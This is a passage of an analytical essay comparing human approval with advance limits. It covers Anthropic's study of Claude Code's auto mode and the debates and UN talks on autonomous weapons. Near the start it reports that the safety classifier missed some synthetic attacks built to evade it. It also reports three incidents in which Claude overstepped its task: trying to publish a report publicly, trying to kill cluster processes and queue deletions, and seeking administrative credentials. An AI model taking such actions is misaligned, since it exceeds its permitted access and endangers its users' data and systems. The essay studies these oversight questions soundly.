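The right-hand column is the strongest evidence against human approval. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had caught only six of those. A person no more attentive than these testers would have added almost no protection by checking everything the classifier allowed.

Attention also declined over a session. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts blocked about 5%. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

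Three things weaken these numbers somewhat. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have hurt them, and someone with a live customer database to lose might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. And a checker that blocked every command would score 100%, so the classifier's 89% means little without a figure for how often it blocks harmless work. But even if users with something at stake caught three times the testers' 13.6%, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

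Anthropic also has evidence from real use, drawn from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The sample also contained only flagged sessions, so the percentages are not the rates of harm in ordinary use.

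### From weak approvals to fixed limits

These results show that approvals are unreliable, but they don't yet show that limits set in advance are reliable, because the classifier is not such a limit. The classifier also missed 12% of the synthetic attacks designed to get past it when the safety company Apollo Research tested it, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

The case for enforced limits is that they don't depend on anyone's judgement while the system is running. If a firm runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a machine with no internet connection, the agent can't send data out, however often it tries or however tired the user is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. People still have to do this work, but they do it once for each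 capability, when they are thinking about security, rather than in the middle of another task.

Three incidents inside Anthropic show what fixed limits might have done. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped all three. Even if nothing had detected a problem, a ban on outside connections would have stopped the first, a cap on the number of deletions would have stopped the second, and a credential that could not grant administrative roles would have stopped the third.

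But someone has to set those limits first, and users who are too tired or impatient to read prompts may also be too impatient to write narrow rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed anything written in Python or another programming language. Since a short program can delete files or send them anywhere, such a rule sets almost no limit.

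People also seem to do better when they make larger decisions earlier. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may often reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they have spotted a danger, but this still shows that they are reading it. This supports the general idea behind the wider loop, that human judgement is more useful when people decide what a task should involve than when they confirm its hundredth step.

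Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes Claude makes to production systems.

### When circumstances change

The ICRC raises the main objection to relying on advance limits, which is that circumstances can change after someone sets them, and a person who is watching might notice. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks spotted by aerial reconnaissance. The swarm arrives 20 minutes later, after the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is then whether the drones should hunt for individual tanks nearby that may have belonged to the formation.

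If the drones are still inside their permitted area and time, and tanks are still their permitted target, the limits allow the attack. But the commander approved a strike on one formation in one place, and may not have known about the village where some of the tanks are now hiding. An operator with a video link could see the village and call off the drones.

Supporters of advance limits argue that operators often cannot supervise drones effectively, because the link may be down or the drones may be too fast or too numerous to watch. In those conditions, a supervisor's approval only appears to provide control. Even when they had as long as they liked to read a clearly dangerous command on a screen, most of Anthropic's testers approved it.

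Good information doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos describes a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight in August 2009, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had air support, radio contact and experienced soldiers, and all the reports he received agreed.

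Ramos himself reaches the opposite conclusion to supporters of unsupervised weapons. He thinks machines should help combine reports and flag contradictions, but a person should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. His mistake shows that human judgement is fallible, but not that a weapon relying on fixed limits would have done better on that ridge. The weapon would have needed a way to tell the Rangers' own side from the enemy.

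A better reply is that limits don't need to respond to changes if they expire before much can change. Suppose the tanks can travel at 30 kilometres an hour. Twenty minutes after the last sighting, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle covers only about 20 square kilometres. A commander who launches from nearby and allows five minutes has one-sixteenth as much ground to assess, and the situation there is far less likely to have changed. For some weapons, such a short limit would make a supervisor nearly redundant. But it also rules out the long searches over large areas that make autonomous weapons attractive.

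A system can also call in a person only when it detects a problem. The Pentagon's rule that a weapon must stop or ask works this way, and so does Claude Code, which returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This would probably make people review the remaining requests more carefully, since Anthropic's testers were more alert when they had seen fewer prompts. But it doesn't help with a change the system can't detect, such as the return of a requisitioned truck to its civilian owner.

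## The position that limits are not enough for some uses

Campaigners against autonomous weapons accept that a smaller area or a shorter flight makes many of these weapons easier to control, but they want states to ban those that target people, however tight the limits are. The largest campaign group is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 270 organisations. Its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) calls for a ban on these weapons "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the coalition, and Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, also want this ban.

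The ban would cover any weapon whose target profile represents people, for instance by their weight, body heat, movement or biometrics. It would not cover a weapon that attacks tanks, even though a tank has a crew, because the profile describes the vehicle.

Campaigners give three main reasons. They argue that no target profile can reliably recognise surrender, injury or civilian status. They also hold that killing people based on sensor data denies their dignity, even if the weapon never makes a mistake, and that a decision to take a life requires someone to think about that particular case.

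### Where campaigners go further than the ICRC

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Both sides would allow other autonomous weapons under restrictions. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes the aim as "not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ban is a limit on targets, but states would set it once for everyone, so no commander could relax it in return for a smaller area or a shorter flight.

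The two sides differ more in their reasons and in how far they would extend the rules. The ICRC's 2026 paper argues from the laws of war and leaves ethics, policing and software that recommends targets to other discussions. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) says the treaty should apply to police forces too. At a protest, a weapon would have to distinguish a violent person from someone defending themselves, or a real weapon from a mock one carried to make a point. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* argues that AI-driven systems should not be the main basis for life-and-death decisions, which would restrict some attacks even when a person approves them.

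Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* also proposes banning weapons whose area or duration people cannot limit, and weapons whose permitted targets, time or area could change during an operation without human approval. The second category would include weapons whose own software can widen those limits.

Stop Killer Robots argued in 2021 that banning weapons that target people would change little for most armed forces, because they did not use such weapons extensively. But Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a worrying report by UN experts that drones or autonomous weapons had "hunted down" retreating forces in Libya in 2020. The passage doesn't establish which weapons struck whom, or whether they did so autonomously. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) complains that states in the UN talks have still not addressed weapons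 that target people.

### What a target profile misses

Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that some states, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

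A civilian's legal protection from attack can depend on motives that no sensor detects. In another ICRC example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them keeps that protection, but one who is taking them to help the enemy is directly participating in the fighting and loses it for as long as the participation lasts.

Soldiers may surrender or be badly wounded even if armed forces use these weapons only where there are no civilians, as supporters of operating limits could suggest. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, accepts that a carefully drawn "kill box" could greatly reduce the risk of unlawful attacks, but he doubts that it would make such soldiers any easier to recognise. A time limit doesn't help much either, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and a limit that short would leave the weapon almost no time to search.

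Campaigners also object to how exclusion zones affect people nearby. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) warns that anyone found inside a zone may have to show that they are not a target, although the law requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. A weapon set to attack everyone in the zone would attack a farmer who stayed behind to feed animals, even though the farmer is still a civilian.

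The ICRC adds that using such weapons in large numbers could amount to denial of quarter, the war crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. One munition that fails to recognise a surrender might kill one protected soldier, but an army that released a thousand, knowing they had this flaw, would have to expect many such deaths.

These are strong objections to current weapons, but they depend partly on what machines can recognise. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that if a ban is justified only because machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, the weapons become acceptable once machines can. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and environments. In 2016 Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer recognising soldiers who were out of the fight unless it had human-level general intelligence.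 Ten years later, AI models can describe a scene and reason about what the people in it are doing. A cheap munition flying through smoke may not be able to do the same, but it would be unwise to assume that machines will always fail.

Even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers might not be acceptable. Sparrow argues that an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. He thinks it is fair to demand perfect compliance from soldiers because they are capable of it, even though they seldom achieve it. This shows that a better average doesn't excuse negligence, but it is a less convincing reason to reject a weapon that would save many lives. Sparrow acknowledges that someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths would disagree.

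### Dignity, artillery and tank crews

The dignity argument is meant to apply even if the weapons work perfectly. Human Rights Watch argues that respect for a person's dignity depends on how someone decides to kill them, and that the decision must come from someone who understands what a human life is worth. An autonomous weapon doesn't understand this. Its developers reduce possible victims to data long before any attack, so nobody considers the value of the individual life, either then or at the moment of killing.

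The dignity argument also applies to ordinary weapons, which can't understand whom they kill either. Suppose scouts report an enemy company in a wood and an artillery battery fires twenty shells at it. The gunners don't know which soldiers they will kill, and a shell can't respond if a soldier surrenders. If killing people without considering them as individuals violates their dignity, so does this attack. Sparrow makes a similar comparison with an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates, and with mines, which kill whoever sets them off.

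Campaigners readily condemn anti-personnel mines and cite the treaty that bans them as a precedent. To avoid condemning artillery as well, they can say they object only to weapons that use sensor data about a person to trigger a strike. But it isn't clear why being killed by a shell that detects nothing is more respectful than being killed by a munition that detects a human outline. A better reply is that an artillery commander chooses to shell a particular wood at a particular moment because of a report about the people in it, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon leaves the exact place and time of the strike to the sensor. This reply distinguishes the two cases, but it relies on human deliberation rather than the use of data.

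Tank crews are a harder case for campaigners, because the proposed ban would allow a weapon to kill four soldiers inside a tank after a sensor matched the vehicle's shape. Article 36 admits that many of its objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, but it thinks such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances. A tank is easier to recognise than a foot soldier and its legal status is more stable, so there are practical reasons to treat the two differently. Dignity alone does not explain the difference, because the crew's lives are worth as much as anyone else's.

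Some philosophers doubt that dignity adds anything to the legal objections. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, argues that a process which reliably produces lawful decisions must be responding to legally relevant considerations, so it isn't arbitrary. Even Amanda Sharkey, who supports a ban, writes in a passage quoted by Zając that dignity is "not the most compelling" reason for one.

Sparrow's version of the argument avoids some of these problems. He points out that mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, yet people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared conventions. If most people believe that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for that person's life, under those conventions it does. This argument explains why the weapons could be wrong even if they were accurate, but it depends on public opinion, which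 may soften as the weapons become familiar.

In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomous operation. After a strike, he argues, outsiders often could not tell whether a person or the machine had selected the victim, and so whether the strike had violated anyone's dignity. Baker accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation, but thinks it is an awkward basis for rules of war.

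### Does a decision to kill need thought about the particular person?

The laws of war permit attacks on enemy soldiers but don't require anyone to attack every soldier they see. Article 36 argues that people who plan attacks must keep the freedom to hold fire even when someone fits the description of a valid target. An officer who turns the decision into an algorithm in advance gives up that freedom, because an autonomous weapon will attack anyone who matches its profile, including a soldier bathing in a river whom a sniper might have spared.

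This argument most directly challenges the idea that commanders exercise enough control when they set the limits. A commander can think carefully about enemy soldiers on a particular ridge over the next ten minutes, but not about the individual soldier who will walk in front of the sensor during that time. Tighter limits make the group smaller, but the commander is still making a decision about a group rather than an individual.

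A Lawfare article replies that people will probably still decide whether to deploy these weapons and will supervise them to some extent, and that the greater danger is soldiers feeling more distant from the killing. Zając accepts that the loss of mercy is a real objection, and the only one specific to dignity, but he considers it too weak to justify a worldwide ban. If the weapons would save many lives, an occasional act of mercy might not outweigh saving them. The decision to ban the weapons might therefore depend on how well they perform, even though the principle does not.

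Human decisions in war are also often quick. A soldier who meets an armed man in a doorway may have less than a second to decide, and an operator watching many munitions may have only seconds for each. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Human Rights Watch quotes, allowed for this when he objected to weapons that rule out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible".

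The argument for human deliberation still applies to quick decisions if what matters is that a person sees the particular target and is free to hold fire. A soldier with only a moment to decide may still notice that a man is dropping his gun. An operator who confirms a list of targets from software may see only a location and a score. If deliberation matters, that approval is little better than letting the weapon choose, so it makes sense that Article 36 also objects to some AI targeting tools.

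Whether someone can deliberate before an attack depends on speed, communications and numbers, all of which can change. But soldiers on foot approach more slowly than missiles, so someone will more often be able to look before an attack on people.

### Decisions that AI agents should leave to people

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about software in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. They rank AI systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the system writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that developers should not build systems at the highest one. One of their examples is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people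 discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

This argument is mainly about mistakes, so more reliable agents would weaken it. Developers have also moved towards the kind of system this argument is against. Claude Code writes and runs its own code, and by default it does not ask the user to approve each step. Whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on how strict its enforced limits are.

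Other proposals reserve particular acts for people instead of rejecting a whole class of system. In its 2026 framework, IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask before making a purchase and to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers. These restrictions depend on the model behaving as trained. A firm could enforce the ban on transfers by not giving the agent credentials for the bank account.

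European law reserves some decisions for humans because of their effect on a person. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The EU's AI Act (2024) is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

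The reasons for reserving these acts differ in the same way as the arguments about weapons. If the agent that merges customer records makes a mistake, the firm can restore a backup, and it may reasonably stop checking each merge if the agent's error rate falls far enough. But a customer whose account is to be closed for suspected fraud may have an explanation that isn't in the database, and can fairly expect a person to hear it, even if the agent is usually right. This is a claim to deliberation, though far less is at stake than in war.

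Requiring a human decision achieves little if the person doesn't think about it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and they grew less careful as the number of prompts increased. European data protection authorities recognise the problem and say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A firm is therefore likely to get more careful decisions if it reserves a few serious acts for people than if it asks them to approve everything.

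## The position that limits should be left to states and commanders

Some states agree that armed forces should limit what autonomous weapons do, but don't want a treaty to set those limits. In March 2026 Reuters reported (via ThePrint) that Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed new binding rules because they thought existing law was enough. India and Türkiye share parts of this view. All four set out their positions in Geneva in September 2026, when the UN expert group on autonomous weapons was finishing three years of work. States were also preparing for a conference in November that would decide what came next.

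### Arguments against fixed limits

Russia mainly argues that the general laws of war already cover these weapons. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegation did not see "any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The ICRC's own reasoning gives this some support. If users must already be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, then the law already forbids sending a munition over a town for a week. A treaty limit would either repeat that rule or forbid an attack that is currently lawful.

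But a clear limit is easier to apply and to check than a judgement about proportionality. Austria told the meeting that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". States also disagree about what existing law requires. Türkiye, the United States and India have not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. When Türkiye accepted the expert group's text, it said it did not accept the wording as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. A government can therefore argue that existing law is enough while disputing which parts apply to its own forces.

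The right limit also depends on the situation. A munition that searches 10,000 square kilometres of empty ocean for warships for twelve hours may endanger fewer civilians than one that searches a market town for five minutes. A treaty with a one-hour maximum would forbid the ocean search but allow the town search. A treaty that required a time limit but gave no number would still leave commanders to choose the limit.

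This is a good argument against fixed numbers, but the ICRC hasn't proposed any. It is weaker against the ICRC's proposals to allow attacks only on military objectives by nature and only in places without civilians. Neither limit needs a number, and in this example together they would allow the ocean search and forbid the search of the town.

However, these limits could forbid a more accurate weapon. Suppose soldiers fire a mortar from the back of a civilian pickup truck, and jamming prevents anyone from steering a missile towards it. An autonomous munition that recognised the mortar might destroy only the truck, whereas artillery would hit much of the street. The ICRC's limit on targets would rule out the munition, because the truck is not military by nature, but would not rule out the artillery. The rule of proportionality might forbid the shelling too, in which case the commander could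 not attack at all.

Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could do less harm, though it gave no figures. This argument depends on the weapon being able to tell a targeted truck from the others in the street, which the ICRC doubts. India worried that rules might stigmatise new technology and hold back legitimate research.

The last argument is that an enemy may ignore the rules. India told other delegations that states "inhabit different security realities". A country whose enemy sends unsupervised munitions far behind the front may not want to promise to keep its own within a small area. But this objection to a treaty also applies to national limits, because a commander who obeys them faces the same enemy. A treaty would at least let rivals accept the same limits at the same time.

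### Differences between the four states

The four states wanted different things from the talks.

| State | On new rules | On human control | What it wanted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No case for extra restrictions | Each state should choose the form | More discussion in the expert group |
| United States | More detail on how existing law applies | Essential for obeying the law | A longer mandate, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of practice |
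| India | Rules that keep pace with technology and don't impede research | Build on the group's earlier guiding principles | Time to deliberate, and talks on how states apply the principles |
| Türkiye | The talks should not lead to a binding instrument | No need for constant direct control | A framework that records where states agree |

The United States was more open to detail than Russia. It wanted the group to work out "what specific measures states should implement" to support compliance with the law. These could include limits on area or time. It also discussed what the group would need to develop an instrument. Russia accepted that human control matters, but said its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide".

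### How the UN texts worded the limits

States wrote limits into the UN texts, but as advice. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group's 2023 report listed limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation as steps that states should take when necessary.

From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. He circulated versions in November 2024 and May 2025. According to the ICRC, the May version restricted the weapons' targets to military objectives by nature.

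The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained several kinds of limit. States "should" ensure human judgement and control through measures that included:

- "limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation", including the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
- keeping the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and restricting its use to "military objects"
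- ensuring that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
- ensuring that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself

None of these limits was mandatory. The same draft prohibited some things outright, such as using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it used only "should" for the limits, and the phrase "inter alia" (among other things) made them examples. Another paragraph required states to take all the measures into account when designing, developing and using the weapons, but a state could consider a limit and then decide against it.

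Under this draft, a state should help the commander of the two loitering munitions to anticipate and control their effects. It could do this by limiting them to 30 minutes, 100 square kilometres and two strikes. If the state thought a good video link was enough, it could drop the time limit without breaking any rule. Because the draft uses the words "and/or", the state could also rely on self-destruction alone, with no means for a person to stop the munitions.

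The wording on targets, "military objects", was looser than the ICRC wanted. The ICRC treats it as a version of its own restriction to military objectives by nature, but a commander might read it to include a civilian truck that soldiers are using. In July 2026, well before the final session, the Chair circulated a draft report without even this restriction, and in August the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

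### What the expert group removed in September

In den Bosch made some of the September cuts himself. In the revised draft he presented on 3 September, he had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had.

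More changes followed on the last night. The report bears the date of 4 September, but the meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September because the Chair had stopped the clock. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others demanded changes to passages that had wide support, and the text became weaker as a result. The group:

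- removed references to the design and development of the weapons
- removed the reference to ethical considerations
- removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law

*The Washington Post* gave a similar account on 26 September, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary by the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), describes a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice the number of diplomats in other delegations. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

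Delegates' public statements the following week support much of this. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human judgement and control. France listed several missing elements, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

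The group probably removed the limit on changing mission parameters in its final hours. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye still referred to that provision by its paragraph number on the last day, before the group adopted the report. The removal is a serious loss for anyone who relies on limits set in advance, because a weapon that can extend its own area or flying time may exceed the limits its commander chose.

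IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) may overstate the change when it repeats the *Post*'s report that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The nearest provision in the December draft called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly for the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander could do that before launch, without seeing any particular target. Unless the group had strengthened the provision in 2026, the text lost a requirement for a general legal assessment, not for a review of each target.

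It is less clear whether the limits on targets, duration, area and scale survived as examples. Human Rights Watch didn't list them among the losses, although it would have had good reason to if they had been cut. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the final report still specified how people exercise control, with measures to support it. On 3 September he had described one provision as essentially the language of the 2023 report with some clarification. He may have meant the provision on limits, since the 2023 report contained them. But Panama's complaint about missing practical guidance could mean that the limits were removed.

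Either way, the limits did not become duties, because the group adopted its text as possible elements of an instrument without deciding what kind. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that even the sentences with "must" only reflected obligations each state already had.

According to 谭's summary of the *Post*, several provisions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons resemble protections cut from the UN text. This fits the view that such rules belong in national policy, but a weakness of national policy is that a government can rewrite it alone. The Pentagon was already revising the directive on President Trump's orders, and by late September it had not published the new version.

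### Which weapons the text covers

States also had to agree on which weapons the text covered. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the final definition, a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator.

Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch put on record how it understood the definition. A weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets, such as military radars, and it picks the objects within that class. The definition treats a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, differently if the people planning the attack picked out that group themselves. So the swarm in the earlier example, launched against one formation of enemy tanks, might fall outside the definition, even though no person decides which tank each drone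 hits. Any limits that depended on the definition would then not apply to the swarm.

In other ways the definition is broad. Earlier drafts, including one from June 2026, required the parts of an autonomous weapon to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that identify the target, confirm it and fire may change from one attack to the next. It might then be hard to say in advance which system a limit applies to, or who should set it.

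### The Review Conference of November 2026

By then, support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Chair's draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70. Halfway through the Review Conference in Geneva (16 to 21 November 2026), 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

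Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the week's negotiations over the mandate. He favours a treaty and criticises both countries. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. One disputed sentence would have made the protocol's main purpose to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That is close to the Russian and American argument that existing law is enough.

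On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a weaker text, to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions".

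The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on the text until 2028, and the conference left the group to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story, presented this result as a step towards an agreement, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasised the failure to start treaty talks. The mandate leaves room for a binding treaty, but Russia and the United States can each veto one. Losing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter as much as losing "negotiate", because states could now finish an instrument that contains no limits.

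Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention. Such a treaty could avoid the veto, but it would probably not bind the countries that used the veto. In September, Japan and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major powers in the talks. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but also warned against moving the discussion to another forum. Until states agree on something stronger, governments and their commanders will keep setting the limits under existing law, which is largely what Russia wanted.

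### Six questions that divide the four positions

The ICRC, the supporters of limits without supervision, the campaigners for a ban and the governments that want to decide for themselves disagree on six questions:

1. Can the limit-setter foresee what the system might encounter inside the limits?
2. Do limits on what a system may act on hold, particularly when an AI agent can look for ways around them?
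3. Does a time limit end the danger, and does it do so before circumstances change?
4. Does a cap on scale contain the damage, or can a few permitted acts still cause great harm?
5. Is the person who sets the limits accountable for what the system does within them?
6. Do limits stay tight when rivals loosen theirs?

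## Whether the limit-setter can foresee what lies inside the limits

A limit on area or time restricts where and when a weapon may act, but it doesn't change what is there. To follow the ICRC's rule that every possible strike must be lawful, the commander of the two munitions must know roughly what they will encounter and how their sensors will respond. Tight limits make this easier to learn because a small area takes less time to survey, but someone still has to survey it.

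The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguished reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A munition that made one mistake in a thousand desert trials may be reliable, but its user still doesn't know what it will do in a town after rain. The ICRC thought that limits on the task, surroundings, time and area could make the consequences more predictable, but doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the law except in very narrow scenarios and simple environments.

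### A simple model of exposure

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A "protected object" here is anything the weapon must not strike, such as a civilian car or a friendly vehicle. Some of these objects are in the area when the weapon starts, and others arrive while it is active. If there are d of them per square kilometre in an area A, and r more arrive each hour for D hours, the number the weapon meets is:

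M = dA + rD

Suppose each of M objects has the same small probability, p, of triggering a wrongful strike. On average there will be pM wrongful triggers, but the weapon can't carry out more strikes than its cap, N. The expected number of wrongful strikes is therefore at most the smaller of pM and N.

Suppose a box of 100 square kilometres contains one protected object for every five square kilometres (d = 0.2), five more arrive each hour, and each object has a 1% chance of triggering a strike. In two hours the munitions meet 20 + 10 = 30 objects, and the chance of at least one wrongful trigger is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. In 24 hours they meet 140 objects, and the chance rises to 76%.

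Shortening the munitions' flight to half an hour still leaves a 20% chance, because 20 of the objects were there from the start. To reduce it much further, the commander needs a smaller or emptier area, or a weapon that makes fewer mistakes. An area of 5 by 5 kilometres would contain five objects at the start instead of 20, and the chance over half an hour would fall to about 7%, even if as many new objects arrived as in the larger area.

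These results are only as accurate as the commander's estimates. The last two rows of this table show the results when one estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Case | Objects met | Average wrongful triggers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, estimates correct | 30 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 24 hours, estimates correct | 140 | 1.4 | 76% |
| Two hours, p is really 10% | 30 | 3.0 | 96% |
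| Two hours, d is really 2 per square km | 210 | 2.1 | 88% |

In both of those rows the commander still believes the chance is 26%, and the area and time limits give no sign of the error. Only the cap still helps, because two munitions allow no more than two wrongful strikes, however bad the estimates are. But the cap doesn't limit the harm from each strike, which might hit an empty car or a bus with forty people on board.

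In the ICRC's reading, the law doesn't let a commander rely on the cap in this way. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC said that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing which objects, if any, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. A commander who has no idea of p therefore shouldn't launch, even with a cap of one.

The model also holds only if mistakes happen independently, and in practice many share a cause. Suppose a sensor works perfectly in clear weather but mistakes every van for a radar vehicle in fog, and one day in a hundred is foggy. The average error rate is still 1%. But fifty clear days of testing would reveal no mistakes, and on the foggy day the weapon would treat every van in the box as a target.

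### The Patriot shootings of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Boulanin and colleagues treated the shootings as failures of supervision, but official inquiries also found failures of foresight. The Tornado's case shows how a target profile written in advance performed in airspace very different from what its engineers had planned for. The Patriot's crew made the decision to fire, so the case doesn't test a weapon that acts without human approval.

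The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that allied forces quickly gained control of the air, so most of what the batteries detected was friendly. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft, enough for even a very unlikely failure to happen.

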